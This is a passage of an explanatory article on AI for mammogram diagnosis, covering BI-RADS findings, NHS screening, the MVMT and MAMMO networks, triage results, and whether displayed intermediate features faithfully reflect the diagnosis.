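# Showing radiologists the features behind an automated mammogram diagnosis: do such explanations help?

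## What do radiologists look for in a mammogram?

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Radiologists read mammograms to find cancer, often before a woman can feel anything wrong, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now analyze them too. Many systems output only a number for the likelihood of cancer. Some, such as the 2019 network MVMT, also output findings that a radiologist would put in a report: the type of abnormality, how suspicious it is, how visible it is, and how dense the breast is. Such a finding is called an intermediate feature when it is displayed beside the diagnosis. Intermediate features are meant to make a system's diagnosis easier to check, because doctors already know how to judge these findings.

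### Four images and two readers

A screening examination consists of four images, two of each breast. In the craniocaudal view, the X-rays pass straight down through the breast. In the mediolateral oblique view, they pass at about 45 degrees, from the upper inner side to the lower outer side. The oblique view shows the most tissue, including the upper outer part of the breast. The craniocaudal view shows the inner part. *Automated Assessment of Breast Positioning Quality in Screening Mammography* explains that this view also lets the radiologist see behind tissue that might hide a lesion on the oblique view.

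Radiologists need two views of each breast because an X-ray flattens the breast into a single image. Two strands of normal tissue that cross can look like a lump, and a real lump can disappear behind glandular tissue. Something that appears in both views is more likely to be real, and its two positions show where in the breast it lies. Radiologists also compare the left breast with the right, and look more closely at tissue on one side that has no counterpart on the other. They compare both breasts with earlier mammograms too, because a spot that has not changed in six years worries them less than a new one. A multi-view network imitates part of this process by combining the four images into one judgement.

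In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for screening every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday, according to *Breast screening pathway requirements*, the official description of the programme. Two readers must examine every set of images. The second may work without knowing the first one's opinion. The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, cites evidence that such blind reading finds more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. If the two readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, which is called arbitration. Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms* reports that, in records of 805,206 British women, this arrangement found more cancers and recalled fewer women than one reader working alone.

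Recall means an appointment at an assessment clinic, where staff examine the breast, take further images and, if doubt remains, remove a little tissue with a needle (a biopsy). A team from several specialties then discusses every woman who had a biopsy and agrees on the outcome. The screening radiologist therefore decides who should come back, not who has cancer. Most women who come back do not have cancer. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports 68,664 referrals for further checks in 2023–24 and 16,677 cancers, roughly one for every four women referred. The following year, the programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

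Unlike a screening mammogram, a diagnostic mammogram is for a woman who already has a lump or another symptom. The radiologist chooses additional views to suit the symptom. Cancer is more common among these women than among those being screened, so the same finding can be more likely to indicate cancer.

### The vocabulary of findings

Until the late 1980s, mammography reports varied between hospitals and were often vague. The American College of Radiology (ACR) responded with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which sets standard terms for breast findings and a scale for the overall assessment. The first version appeared in 1992, and since 1999 American rules have required a BI-RADS category in every mammography report (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026, *How Does ACR BI-RADS v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*). The ACR announced the current edition, v2025, on 1 December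 2025 (ACR, 2025). It replaced the fifth edition, from 2013, whose terms much of the earlier AI literature uses.

The most familiar finding is a mass. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines it as a three-dimensional object that takes up space, with a contour that bulges outward at least in part. It must appear in two different views, or on consecutive slices of a tomosynthesis scan, a technique that takes X-rays from several angles and assembles them into thin layers. Radiologists describe a mass in three ways:

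- Its shape is oval, lobulated (with one or more indentations), round or irregular.
- Its margin is circumscribed if at least 75% of the edge is sharp, obscured if neighbouring tissue hides a quarter or more of it, indistinct if the edge blurs into its surroundings, and spiculated if lines radiate from it.
- Its density is high, equal or low compared with the same volume of glandular tissue, or the mass contains fat.

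Calcifications are specks of calcium, and most of the types on the ACR's list are typically benign. Radiologists look at their shape and distribution. Large, smooth or ring-shaped specks are usually harmless. Fine, irregular specks in a line, sometimes branching, suggest material inside a milk duct. Kaplan and Aydemir report that about 50–70% of these prove malignant, compared with roughly 7–29% of the other suspicious forms. A triangular group pointing at the nipple suggests that the specks lie in one duct and its branches, while specks scattered through the whole breast do not.

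In architectural distortion, the normal pattern of the tissue is pulled out of shape, but no definite mass is visible. Cancer can cause this, but so can a surgical scar or a radial scar, which is a benign, star-shaped growth.

An asymmetry is an area of extra tissue in one breast that doesn't meet the definition of a mass. If it appears in only one view, it is often overlapping normal tissue. A focal asymmetry appears in both views and covers less than a quarter of the breast, while a global asymmetry covers at least a quarter. Kaplan and Aydemir put the chance that a focal asymmetry is due to cancer at 7.4–12.8% in screening and 19.7–26.7% in diagnostic examinations.

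Some terms changed between editions, so an older network may display outdated ones. ACR (2025) removed "microlobulated" as a margin term for mammograms and tells radiologists to call such a margin indistinct. It brought back "lobulated" as a shape. It also dropped "developing asymmetry" because the other terms describe what an image shows, not how it has changed. A new or growing asymmetry is still suspicious.

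### Why the edge of a mass matters

The margin is perhaps the easiest of these features to connect with what a tumour does. Many cancers cause the surrounding tissue to form fibrous strands, a response called a desmoplastic reaction. The strands run outward from the tumour and appear on the X-ray as spicules. *Association of the imaging characteristics of desmoplasia on digital breast tomosynthesis* found that tumours with long spicules more often had a low rate of cell division, presumably because slow growth leaves time for the reaction. A benign mass such as a cyst usually expands without invading nearby tissue, so its edge stays smooth.

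The rule has exceptions. Some fast-growing cancers push the tissue aside and keep a well-defined margin, and spicules also occur in benign conditions. *Mammographically detected spicules associated with malignant breast tumors* states that the exact mechanism behind malignant spicules is not fully understood.

A mass's shape, density and margin help radiologists judge whether it is malignant. *Diagnostic accuracy of digital breast tomosynthesis in combination with 2D mammography* covers 258 masses. Of the 152 with an irregular shape, high density, or a spiculated or indistinct margin, 88.8% were malignant, compared with 8.5% of the 106 that looked benign. The second figure probably overstates the risk of an ordinary smooth mass, because doctors had biopsied the benign-looking masses only after ultrasound raised a suspicion. *The dilemma of recalling well-circumscribed masses in a screening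 population*, a literature review with Dutch screening data, gives a malignancy rate of 0–2% for probably benign circumscribed masses that doctors kept under observation, and 10–12% for solitary circumscribed masses that were new or growing. The word "circumscribed" on a screen should therefore reassure a radiologist much less if the previous mammogram shows nothing in that spot.

### Assessment categories and breast density

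After describing the findings, the radiologist assigns the examination a category. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) note in *BI-RADS v2025* that the scale keeps the overall structure of the previous edition, although category 0 now separates two reasons for calling an examination incomplete. The probabilities and actions below come from ACR.

| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | What follows |
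|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not applicable | More images, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months or continued surveillance |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
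| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Treatment |

"Spiculated" describes a margin visible on the image, so a second person can look and disagree. "Category 4C" is an opinion about the chance of cancer, and a network that displays a level of suspicion beside its diagnosis nearly repeats the diagnosis.

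Radiologists record breast density separately, as A (almost entirely fatty), B (scattered areas of dense tissue), C (heterogeneously dense) or D (extremely dense). Fat looks dark on an X-ray, while glandular tissue and tumours both look white, so dense tissue can hide a cancer. Dense tissue is also associated with a higher risk of having cancer; Kaplan and Aydemir cite an odds ratio of 1.6 for extremely dense breasts. Before 2013, radiologists graded density by the percentage of dense tissue. Now a breast that is less than half dense can still be a C if the dense part could obscure a small mass.

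Software may assign the density letter in a different way. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial system that averages its density measurements from the two views, then assigns a letter from A to D using cutoffs of 3.5%, 7.5% and 15.5%.

Some networks also output conspicuity, or how clearly an abnormality shows on the image. The ACR's form has no field for it. Conspicuity does not measure danger, since a large cancer in dense tissue may be hard to see and a harmless calcification may be obvious.

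### Scoring a reader or a machine

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it clears. The same AI can have different sensitivity and specificity depending on the cut-off score for recalling patients. Suppose an AI scores five women from 0 to 100. Two have cancer and score 90 and 40. Three are healthy and score 60, 20 and 10. If the clinic recalls everyone above 70, it catches one of the two cancers and clears all three healthy women, so sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%. If it recalls everyone above 30, it catches both cancers but also recalls one healthy woman, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 67%.

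AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on choosing a cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a random person with cancer scores higher than a random person without, counting a tie as half. In the example, pairing each of the two women with cancer with each of the three healthy women gives six pairs. The woman with cancer who scored 90 is above all three healthy women, and the one who scored 40 is above two of them, so five of the six pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Van Winkel and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.95 for their commercial system on six sets of examinations.

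The share of a clinic's recalls that are false alarms depends on how common cancer is, so the clinic cannot work it out from AUROC alone. If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 women, 9 of whom have cancer, it finds about 8 of the cancers and flags about 99 healthy women, so only about one recalled woman in 13 has the disease. Research collections often contain a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees (14–30% of the examinations in van Winkel's data), so a much larger share of the same test's recalls would be correct there.

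### What an AI can show beside its answer

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review by Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), distinguishes explanations that designers add to a finished network from those they build into its computation. Differences in what the screen shows are more obvious to the radiologist, and three kinds of display matter most.

Named features are words or grades, such as "irregular mass", "spiculated margin" or "density B", that a radiologist can compare with the image. A concept bottleneck model computes its diagnosis only from such features. Other networks produce the features alongside the diagnosis, and the two may not agree.

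A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks the regions with the most influence on the output. Grad-CAM, a common technique, calculates how strongly the score for "cancer" responds to each region of an internal layer of the network, then projects the result back onto the mammogram as a coarse patch of colour. If the patch covers a mass, the radiologist can see the location but cannot tell whether the margin, the density or something nearby raised the score. Pesapane and colleagues also point out that the evidence in a mammogram can be awkward to mark with a patch because it may be tiny, form no discrete object, or be spread over several views.

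The third kind of explanation shows similar past cases. The system displays earlier images, or typical fragments of them called prototypes, that it calculates are similar to the new one. If the outcomes are known, the radiologist can see, for example, that four of the five most similar cases were cancer. The radiologist may still not know why the system judged the images similar, since two images can match in the margins of a mass or only in the overall brightness of the breast.

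People who favour named features hope they will help doctors catch the AI's errors and judge when to trust it. If the AI reports a spiculated margin and the radiologist sees a smooth one, the radiologist has a reason to distrust the diagnosis. If the features fit the image, the radiologist has grounds to rely on the AI in a case where they could otherwise only guess. Both hopes assume that the features are usually accurate and that they are related to how the network reached its diagnosis. The second assumption concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the output depended on.

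One concern is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when one's own evidence contradicts it. A radiologist who notices a faint distortion may dismiss it because the AI gives a low score, or may recall a woman with a plainly benign cyst because the score is high. Showing the features behind the score could protect against this by prompting the radiologist to look at the image again. It could also make the bias worse, because a wrong diagnosis that comes with a description of margin, shape and density looks much like a colleague's report. Second readers face a similar difficulty when they know the first reader's opinion, and the NHS software offers blind reading so that they can form their own judgement first.

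## How does one network give both a diagnosis and a list of features?

MVMT reaches its diagnosis in two steps. An image network processes each of the four mammograms separately and outputs a provisional diagnosis and several findings for each. A final classifier then combines these outputs with facts about the patient to give one diagnosis for the whole examination. In *Multi-view Multi-task Learning for Improving Autonomous Mammogram Diagnosis*, Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar (2019) presented the system as a way to diagnose mammograms without a radiologist, but they also wanted radiologists to be able to check its answers.

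### From four images to 76 numbers

The image network is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image to detect edges and textures, then combines these into larger patterns. Kyono and colleagues started with InceptionResNetV2, which had already been trained to classify everyday photographs, and trained it further on mammograms. To fit the mammograms in their graphics cards' memory, they first shrank each one to 960 by 1,264 pixels, which probably removed some detail from the finest calcifications.

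Near its end, the image network has a layer of 1,024 units that summarizes the mammogram. All six outputs come from this shared layer.

| Output | Possible answers | Numbers | Source of the correct answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Malignant; benign or normal | 2 | Biopsy or surgery, where done |
| Sign | None, circumscribed mass, spiculated mass, microcalcification, distortion, asymmetrical density | 6 | Radiologist |
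| Suspicion | Normal, benign, probably benign, suspicious, malignant | 5 | Radiologist |
| Conspicuity | Not visible, barely visible, visible but not clear, clearly visible | 4 | Radiologist |
| Breast density | 0–100% | 1 | Radiologist |
| Age | Years | 1 | Patient's record |

That makes 19 numbers per image. *MAMMO* (Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar, 2018) gives the same count for an earlier version of the network. An output with several possible answers has one number for each. For the sign, the network might give 0.7 to "spiculated mass", 0.2 to "distortion" and very little to the other four, and the screen would show "spiculated mass".

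The list has far fewer terms than radiologists use to describe mammograms. A mass with an indistinct margin has no category of its own, and the network outputs nothing about the shape of a mass or the distribution of calcifications. It reports only one sign per image, even if the mammogram contains both a mass and calcifications. It gives density as a percentage instead of a BI-RADS letter because the radiologists recorded density by marking a point on a 10-centimetre line.

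The final classifier receives 19 numbers from each of the four images, or 76 in all, plus patient data such as age. It passes them through layers of 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units. The numbers from each view are always in the same positions, so the classifier can learn to compare the left breast with the right. For example, a density of 45% in one breast and 25% in the other could raise the score for cancer even if 45% in both would not. But eight of the 76 numbers are the provisional diagnoses, so the classifier could in principle produce a diagnosis without using the findings.

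Other multi-view networks of the time combined the images at a larger internal layer. If MVMT did this, its final classifier would have 4,096 image inputs (four times 1,024), and the classifier's first layer would have about 8.4 million adjustable weights, compared with about 156,000 for 76 inputs. Kyono and colleagues chose the smaller input partly because they had limited data, and a network with fewer weights is less likely to memorize its training examples.

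### Training on six tasks at once

During training, the image network makes its six predictions for a mammogram, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. The training software adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to more images. In a multi-task network, the total loss is a weighted sum of the losses for the separate tasks. For MVMT it can be written as:

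total loss = a × diagnosis loss + b × sign loss + c × suspicion loss + d × conspicuity loss + e × density loss + f × age loss

Kyono and colleagues gave diagnosis at least as much weight as the other five tasks combined (a ≥ b + c + d + e + f), but they do not list the values. If a were 5 and the other weights were each 1, a diagnosis loss would count five times as much as an equal loss on the sign. After each round of training, they also checked the AUROC for diagnosis and kept the version that scored best on it, regardless of its accuracy on the features, so the findings on the screen come from a network tuned mainly for diagnosis.

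For density and age, the loss is the squared error. For the other outputs it is a focal loss, −2(1 − p)² log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.002 when p is 0.9 and about 3.7 when p is 0.1, which is roughly 1,770 times as much. With the more usual loss, −log p, the ratio would be only about 22. The focal loss gives easy cases very little weight, which helps when most of the women are healthy and a network could lower its loss just by becoming more certain about them.

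The extra tasks can improve the diagnosis because all six tasks share the same internal layers. A biopsy result shows that a woman has cancer, but not which part of the image matters. With only about a thousand cancers to learn from, the network may learn patterns that separate these particular women only by chance. Training on the label "spiculated mass" pushes the shared layers to detect radiating lines, which the diagnosis output can then use. The network is also less likely to keep a chance pattern if the same layers must help estimate density and age. This is why it learns to predict a woman's age from her mammogram even though the clinic already knows it.

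Multi-task training can also use mammograms without a confirmed diagnosis. *Leveraging Multi-Task Learning to Cope With Poor and Missing Labels of Mammograms* addresses the problem that biopsy reports are often missing and many apparently normal cases have no follow-up. A network trained only on confirmed diagnoses has to leave these mammograms out.

Training shared layers on all the tasks can also make the diagnosis worse, because the tasks may need different information from the image and must all use the same 1,024 units to represent it.

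After training the image network, Kyono and colleagues fixed its weights and trained only the final classifier. They had set aside 2,000 women for cross-validation, and used three quarters of the rest for the image network and one quarter for the final classifier. The split matters because a network is usually more accurate on the images it was trained on than on new ones. A classifier that learned from those same images would give too much weight to the network's findings for a new patient.

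### The women in the Tommy dataset

The mammograms came from the Tommy trial, which compared tomosynthesis with ordinary mammography at six NHS screening centres. The dataset covers over 7,000 women, more than 1,000 of whom had cancer. Most of the women were aged 47 to 73 and had been recalled after routine screening. The others were aged 40 to 49, had a family history of breast cancer and were screened every year. In roughly half the women, overlapping tissue made an ordinary mammogram look suspicious when it should not have.

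The number of patients varies between the team's papers, from 7,060 in the MVMT paper to 8,162 in the MAMMO paper. Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar, in *Improving Workflow Efficiency for Mammography Using Machine Learning*, give the most detailed breakdown. They count 1,299 women with cancer among 7,463, or 17.4%, compared with about 0.9% in NHS screening. The signs were strongly related to the outcome:

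| Sign recorded by the radiologist | Share with cancer |
|---|---|
| Spiculated mass | 87.5% |
| Distortion | 50.2% |
| Microcalcification | 27.1% |
| Asymmetry | 18.2% |
| Circumscribed mass | 7.5% |
| None | 2.8% |

Recognizing these signs was a sensible extra task because a network that could do it reliably would already have a good deal of information about who had cancer.

Screening readers had already cleared most women with plainly normal mammograms, so the healthy women in the dataset are unusually hard to tell apart from those with cancer. The AUROC would probably be higher in ordinary screening, and the team expected this too. But the dataset contains few of the cancers that screening readers overlook, for which a second opinion from a machine would be most valuable.

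The benign labels are also less certain than the malignant ones, because not every woman had a biopsy or a later check-up. However, experts had read both an ordinary mammogram and a tomosynthesis scan for each woman, which makes a missed cancer less likely.

### How much do the extra tasks add?

The plain four-view network, which Kyono and colleagues trained only to diagnose, had an AUROC of 0.793. Adding multi-task training and test-time augmentation raised it to 0.855. In test-time augmentation, which is unrelated to the features, the software makes 100 altered copies of each mammogram by flipping, rotating, stretching or shifting it, runs the network on all of them and averages the answers.

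Two intermediate versions, each with only one of the additions, scored 0.824 and 0.837. Whichever score belongs to multi-task training, it contributed between 0.018 and 0.044 of the total gain of 0.062, depending partly on whether its effect is measured with or without test-time augmentation. A gain of 0.03 means that the network correctly ranks about three more pairs of women in every 100.

The earlier experiments in *MAMMO* used smaller images, of 320 by 416 pixels, and separate the effects more clearly.

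| Version of the network | AUROC, one view | AUROC, four views |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.725 | 0.733 |
| Multi-task training only | 0.736 | 0.754 |
| Test-time augmentation only | 0.770 | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.791 |

With four views, multi-task training added 0.021 on its own and 0.034 on top of test-time augmentation. With one view, it added 0.011 and 0.017. The gains may be larger with four views because the extra tasks then both change what the image network learns and give the final classifier more inputs. That classifier receives 76 numbers, whereas a network that only diagnoses would presumably supply two per image, or eight in all. The one-view results involve no final classifier, so they better show how much the extra tasks improve the image network itself, and that improvement is small.

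These gains are about as large as the variation between groups of patients. In the 2019 experiments, Kyono and colleagues split the 2,000 women into ten groups of 200, each of which would contain roughly 30 cancers. The standard deviation across groups was 0.027 for the plain four-view version and 0.021 for the full one. They report no statistical test of the gain from multi-task training. The gain was positive in every comparison in both papers, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both papers draw on the same collection of patients.

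The team also measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged women who have cancer) against sensitivity. Guessing would give an area of about 0.17, roughly the share of cancers in the data. The plain four-view network scored 0.541 and the full version 0.646. For comparison, Kyono and colleagues retrained a four-view network that Geras and colleagues had developed with more than 200,000 patients and published in 2017. It reached an AUROC of 0.721 on the Tommy data, though the much smaller dataset may have put it at a disadvantage.

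### What the radiologist would see

The MVMT paper illustrates the display with the case of a 60-year-old woman who has no family history of breast cancer. For two of her four images, the sign is asymmetrical density, the suspicion is "malignant" and the conspicuity is "visible". The estimated breast densities for these images are 30% and 33%. For the other two, the sign, suspicion and conspicuity are all "none", and the densities are 23% and 25%. The overall diagnosis is malignant. A separate panel highlights the pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive.

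A radiologist could look for extra tissue in the highlighted area and make sure that the two suspicious images show the same breast. The densities fit an asymmetry too, but they are weak evidence. The gap between the two pairs is 5 to 10 percentage points, while the network's average error on density is about 14. (Errors that affect both breasts equally would cancel out.)

Kyono and colleagues argue that radiologists would have reason to question the result if the diagnosis and the features didn't match, for example if the network diagnosed cancer but reported a feature that didn't fit. The cases of three patients with cancer in the paper's appendix show how this could work and where it could fail.

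For patient A, the network correctly diagnosed cancer and reported a spiculated mass in both views of the breast, but it rated one view "malignant" and the other "normal". A radiologist looking for inconsistencies would have had reason to doubt the correct diagnosis.

The network missed patient B's cancer. It output no sign, nothing visible and a normal level of suspicion in both views, all of which agreed with the wrong diagnosis. The radiologist had recorded microcalcifications. A reader could have caught the error by comparing the features with the mammogram, but not by comparing them only with the diagnosis.

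The network diagnosed patient C correctly, but the radiologist did not. Both had detected an asymmetrical density, which the radiologist considered benign. Showing the radiologist this feature would not have settled the difference between their diagnoses, which came from how each interpreted the asymmetry.

Three selected cases cannot show how often any of this happens. Kyono and colleagues talked to radiologists about what such a system would need, but they did not test their claim by having doctors read mammograms with and without the features. They also suggest, without testing this, that radiologists could save time by checking only the features the network was uncertain about. The paper does not report how often the diagnosis and the features disagreed among its test patients, or whether the diagnosis was wrong more often when they did, although this test would have been simpler and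 needed no doctors.

### Deciding which mammograms need a radiologist

MAMMO (Man and Machine Mammography Oracle) adds a triage network that receives the same outputs for all four views, along with the patient data and the final classifier's diagnosis. The triage network then either accepts the diagnosis or sends the mammograms to a radiologist.

Kyono and colleagues trained it to send as few women as possible to a radiologist, on condition that the combined system missed no larger share of cancers and raised no larger share of false alarms than radiologists working alone. The loss for each woman can be written as:

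w + r × w × R + c × (1 − w) × C

Here w is 1 if a radiologist reads the mammograms and 0 if the machine does. R is the penalty if the radiologist's diagnosis is wrong, and C is the penalty if the machine's is. The factors r and c set how heavily errors count compared with the work of reading. Suppose both factors are 4 and each error has a penalty of 1. If the radiologist and the machine are both right, the loss is 1 if the radiologist reads the case and 0 if the machine does, so the machine should keep it. If only the radiologist is right, the losses are 1 and 4, so the radiologist should read it. If both are wrong, the losses are 5 and 4, so the machine keeps the case, because having the radiologist read it would not have prevented the error.

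The team tried many values for the two factors and for the cut-off scores. They kept the combination that used radiologists least while staying within both limits on a separate group of patients. They then tested it on 1,000 women, 156 of whom had cancer.

| Who reads the mammograms | Women read by a radiologist | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists only | 1,000 | 120 | 36 | 42 |
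| Machine only | 0 | 61 | 95 | 33 |
| Random split | 572 | 93 | 63 | 45 |
| MAMMO | 572 | 120 | 36 | 41 |

MAMMO left the mammograms of 428 women to the machine alone, which reduced radiologists' readings by 42.8%. The abstract also claims better diagnostic accuracy than radiologists alone, but the improvement was one fewer false alarm. The reduced workload is the more important result, and it depended on choosing the right cases for the machine. On its own, the machine missed 95 of the 156 cancers, and when the same number of women were randomly assigned to it, the combined system missed 63.

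The test retrospectively combined radiologists' recorded diagnoses with the machine's answers, so it cannot show how radiologists would perform if they read only the harder cases all day. It also compared the machine with a single reading, whereas the NHS has two readers for every screening examination. *Triage of 2D Mammographic Images Using Multi-view Multi-task Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kyono, van der Schaar and Gilbert, 2021), the journal version of the work, reports the same 42.8%.

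Kyono and colleagues later redesigned MAMMO as AURA (Autonomous Radiologist Assistant), which lets the machine decide a case only if it classifies the mammograms as negative. They required at least 99% of the women whom the combined system cleared to have no cancer. In a test group where 15% had cancer, AURA could handle 34% of the patients. When the team removed cancers at random until only 1% of the group had the disease, the figure rose to 91%. The second result is less impressive than it sounds because, if 1% of women have cancer, a system that cleared everyone without looking at the images would still meet the 99% requirement.

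In both systems, one network uses the findings to estimate whether another is reliable. A doctor does not need to see the findings for this to work, so the triage results are not evidence that they help a human reader.

### Did extra tasks help in later networks?

MVMT and MAMMO are now early examples of their kind. Their image network dates from 2016, and some newer mammogram systems learn from hundreds of thousands of examinations. With that much data, extra tasks are less necessary to make up for a shortage of confirmed cancers.

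Researchers have also used multi-task training for other reasons. *Multi-task learning to improve performance consistency in mammogram classification* (Tardy and Mateus, 2022) describes a network intended to work equally well on images from different manufacturers' machines. Its training tasks included classifying images, outlining regions in them and reconstructing them. The reported AUROC was about 0.80 across manufacturers. Outlining and reconstruction may help a network learn, but they do not give a radiologist a list of named findings.

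*A Hybrid CNN-VSSM model for Multi-View, Multi-Task Mammography Analysis* (Zafari, Elalfy and colleagues, 2025) describes a design closer to MVMT. The network takes all four views and predicts whether each breast contains cancer and which BI-RADS category, from 1 to 5, it belongs to. The early layers of a convolutional network detect local detail, and a state-space model then relates distant parts of the image to each other.

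The state-space model treats the image as a sequence of patches and carries a running summary from one patch to the next. In its basic form, the summary h after patch number t is

h(t) = A × h(t − 1) + B × x(t)

where x(t) describes the current patch, and A and B determine how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new patch to add. In the version that Zafari and colleagues used, these quantities change with the content of the patch, so the model can keep some information and drop the rest. It scans the image along four different paths, because a single path would separate patches that are neighbours in the image. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of patches. In a transformer, the main alternative, it grows with the square of that number, which is expensive for large mammograms.

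To join the four views, the network calculates a weight for each one, with the weights adding up to 1. A view that shows a lesion clearly can therefore count for more than one that does not. MVMT joins its views after the image network has produced its findings, whereas this network joins them before it has made any prediction. The diagnosis and the BI-RADS category then come from separate outputs. Training gives the two tasks equal weight:

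total loss = 0.5 × diagnosis loss + 0.5 × BI-RADS loss

Zafari and colleagues used a public Chinese collection, with 1,088 patients for training and 272 for validation. They trained each network on both tasks together and on each task alone, first with only the clearest BI-RADS categories and then with more categories. The table shows the results for the version that performed best overall. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity and is averaged over the categories. A perfect score is 1.

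| BI-RADS categories included | Diagnosis AUROC, both tasks | Diagnosis AUROC, one task | BI-RADS F1, both tasks | BI-RADS F1, one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.779 | 0.755 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.460 | 0.490 |

Adding the BI-RADS task raised the AUROC for diagnosis by 0.015 in the easiest setting and by no more than 0.002 in the other two. In the most realistic setting, with all five categories, training on both tasks made the BI-RADS output worse and also made two of the other five networks in the comparison slightly worse at diagnosis.

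Even the small gains are uncertain. Zafari and colleagues used the same 272 validation patients to choose the best version of each network and to report its score. This tends to inflate every score, and a difference of 0.002 could easily come from chance. The AUROC of 0.96 cannot be compared with MVMT's 0.855, because the patients are different and the newer network scores each breast separately.

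The extra task gives a radiologist less information than MVMT's does, because a BI-RADS category nearly repeats the diagnosis and doesn't identify a margin, calcification or asymmetry to look for in the image.

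## Does the diagnosis depend on the features shown?

A feature can be accurate without explaining the diagnosis. Suppose a network correctly reports that a mass has a spiculated margin, but its cancer score comes from the brightness of the surrounding tissue. The radiologist then sees a correct finding that played no part in the diagnosis. A feature can also be wrong and still explain the diagnosis. If a network misidentifies crossing strands of normal tissue as spicules and outputs "malignant" for that reason, a radiologist who notices the error knows that the diagnosis is unsupported.

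Whether a radiologist can draw that conclusion depends on how the designers connected the features to the diagnosis.

### Three ways to connect them

Many networks have side outputs, which means that they compute the features and the diagnosis separately from a shared summary h of the image x:

h = s(x), features = g(h), diagnosis = q(h)

The formula for the diagnosis does not include the features. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that changing a feature in a network like this does not change its prediction.

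A concept bottleneck model computes the diagnosis from the features alone:

features = g(x), diagnosis = f(features)

MVMT is a mixed case, because its final classifier k receives each view's own cancer score as well as the features, and could rely on either:

diagnosis = k(four sets of features, four cancer scores, patient data)

Now suppose that a network outputs "circumscribed" and "malignant" for the same mass, which is unusual but possible.

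If the features are side outputs, they give the radiologist a reason to look again but do not show what produced the diagnosis. For example, if the radiologist sees a spiculated margin where the network reported a different kind, the margin output is wrong. The cancer score could still be right, because the network did not calculate it from the margin output.

In a bottleneck, some other feature must have outweighed the margin, and the radiologist can find out which. Take a simple invented formula in which each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

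score = −1 − 2 × circumscribed + 3 × irregular shape + 2 × high density

A mass with all three features scores 2, which the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns into an 88% probability of cancer. The irregular shape contributes most to the score. If the radiologist sees an oval mass instead, removing "irregular shape" lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27%.

In the mixed case, the classifier may have combined the smooth margin with a marked difference between the breasts, or it may have passed on a high cancer score from one view. A radiologist who sees only the screen cannot tell which happened, but someone with access to the software could find out by changing the features while keeping the four cancer scores fixed.

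Even in a bottleneck model, the formula shows how the features affect the model's diagnosis, not whether they cause the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help a model predict arthritis without causing it.

### What the bottleneck costs

Basing a diagnosis only on a short list of features should make it less accurate if the image contains other useful information. Koh and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

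They trained the bottleneck in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the correct features and g learns separately to recognize them. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn together to reduce a combined loss:

total loss = diagnosis loss + λ × feature loss

The factor λ sets how much the features matter. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no meaningful features.

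| Design | Knee grade, typical error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Side outputs | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck network graded the knees no worse than the ordinary network did, probably because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. On the birds, it did 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points worse, and the network with side outputs did best.

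Breast cancer is a harder case than arthritis grading, because the correct answer comes from a biopsy and no list of findings determines it. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, compared the same image network with and without a bottleneck. With the bottleneck, the AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.818 on mammograms and from 0.935 to 0.918 on ultrasound images. The mammogram difference is well within the variation between their test runs. A bottleneck may therefore reduce performance only slightly in breast imaging, at least when the images are already cropped to the lesion, as they were here.

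### Features that carry more than their names

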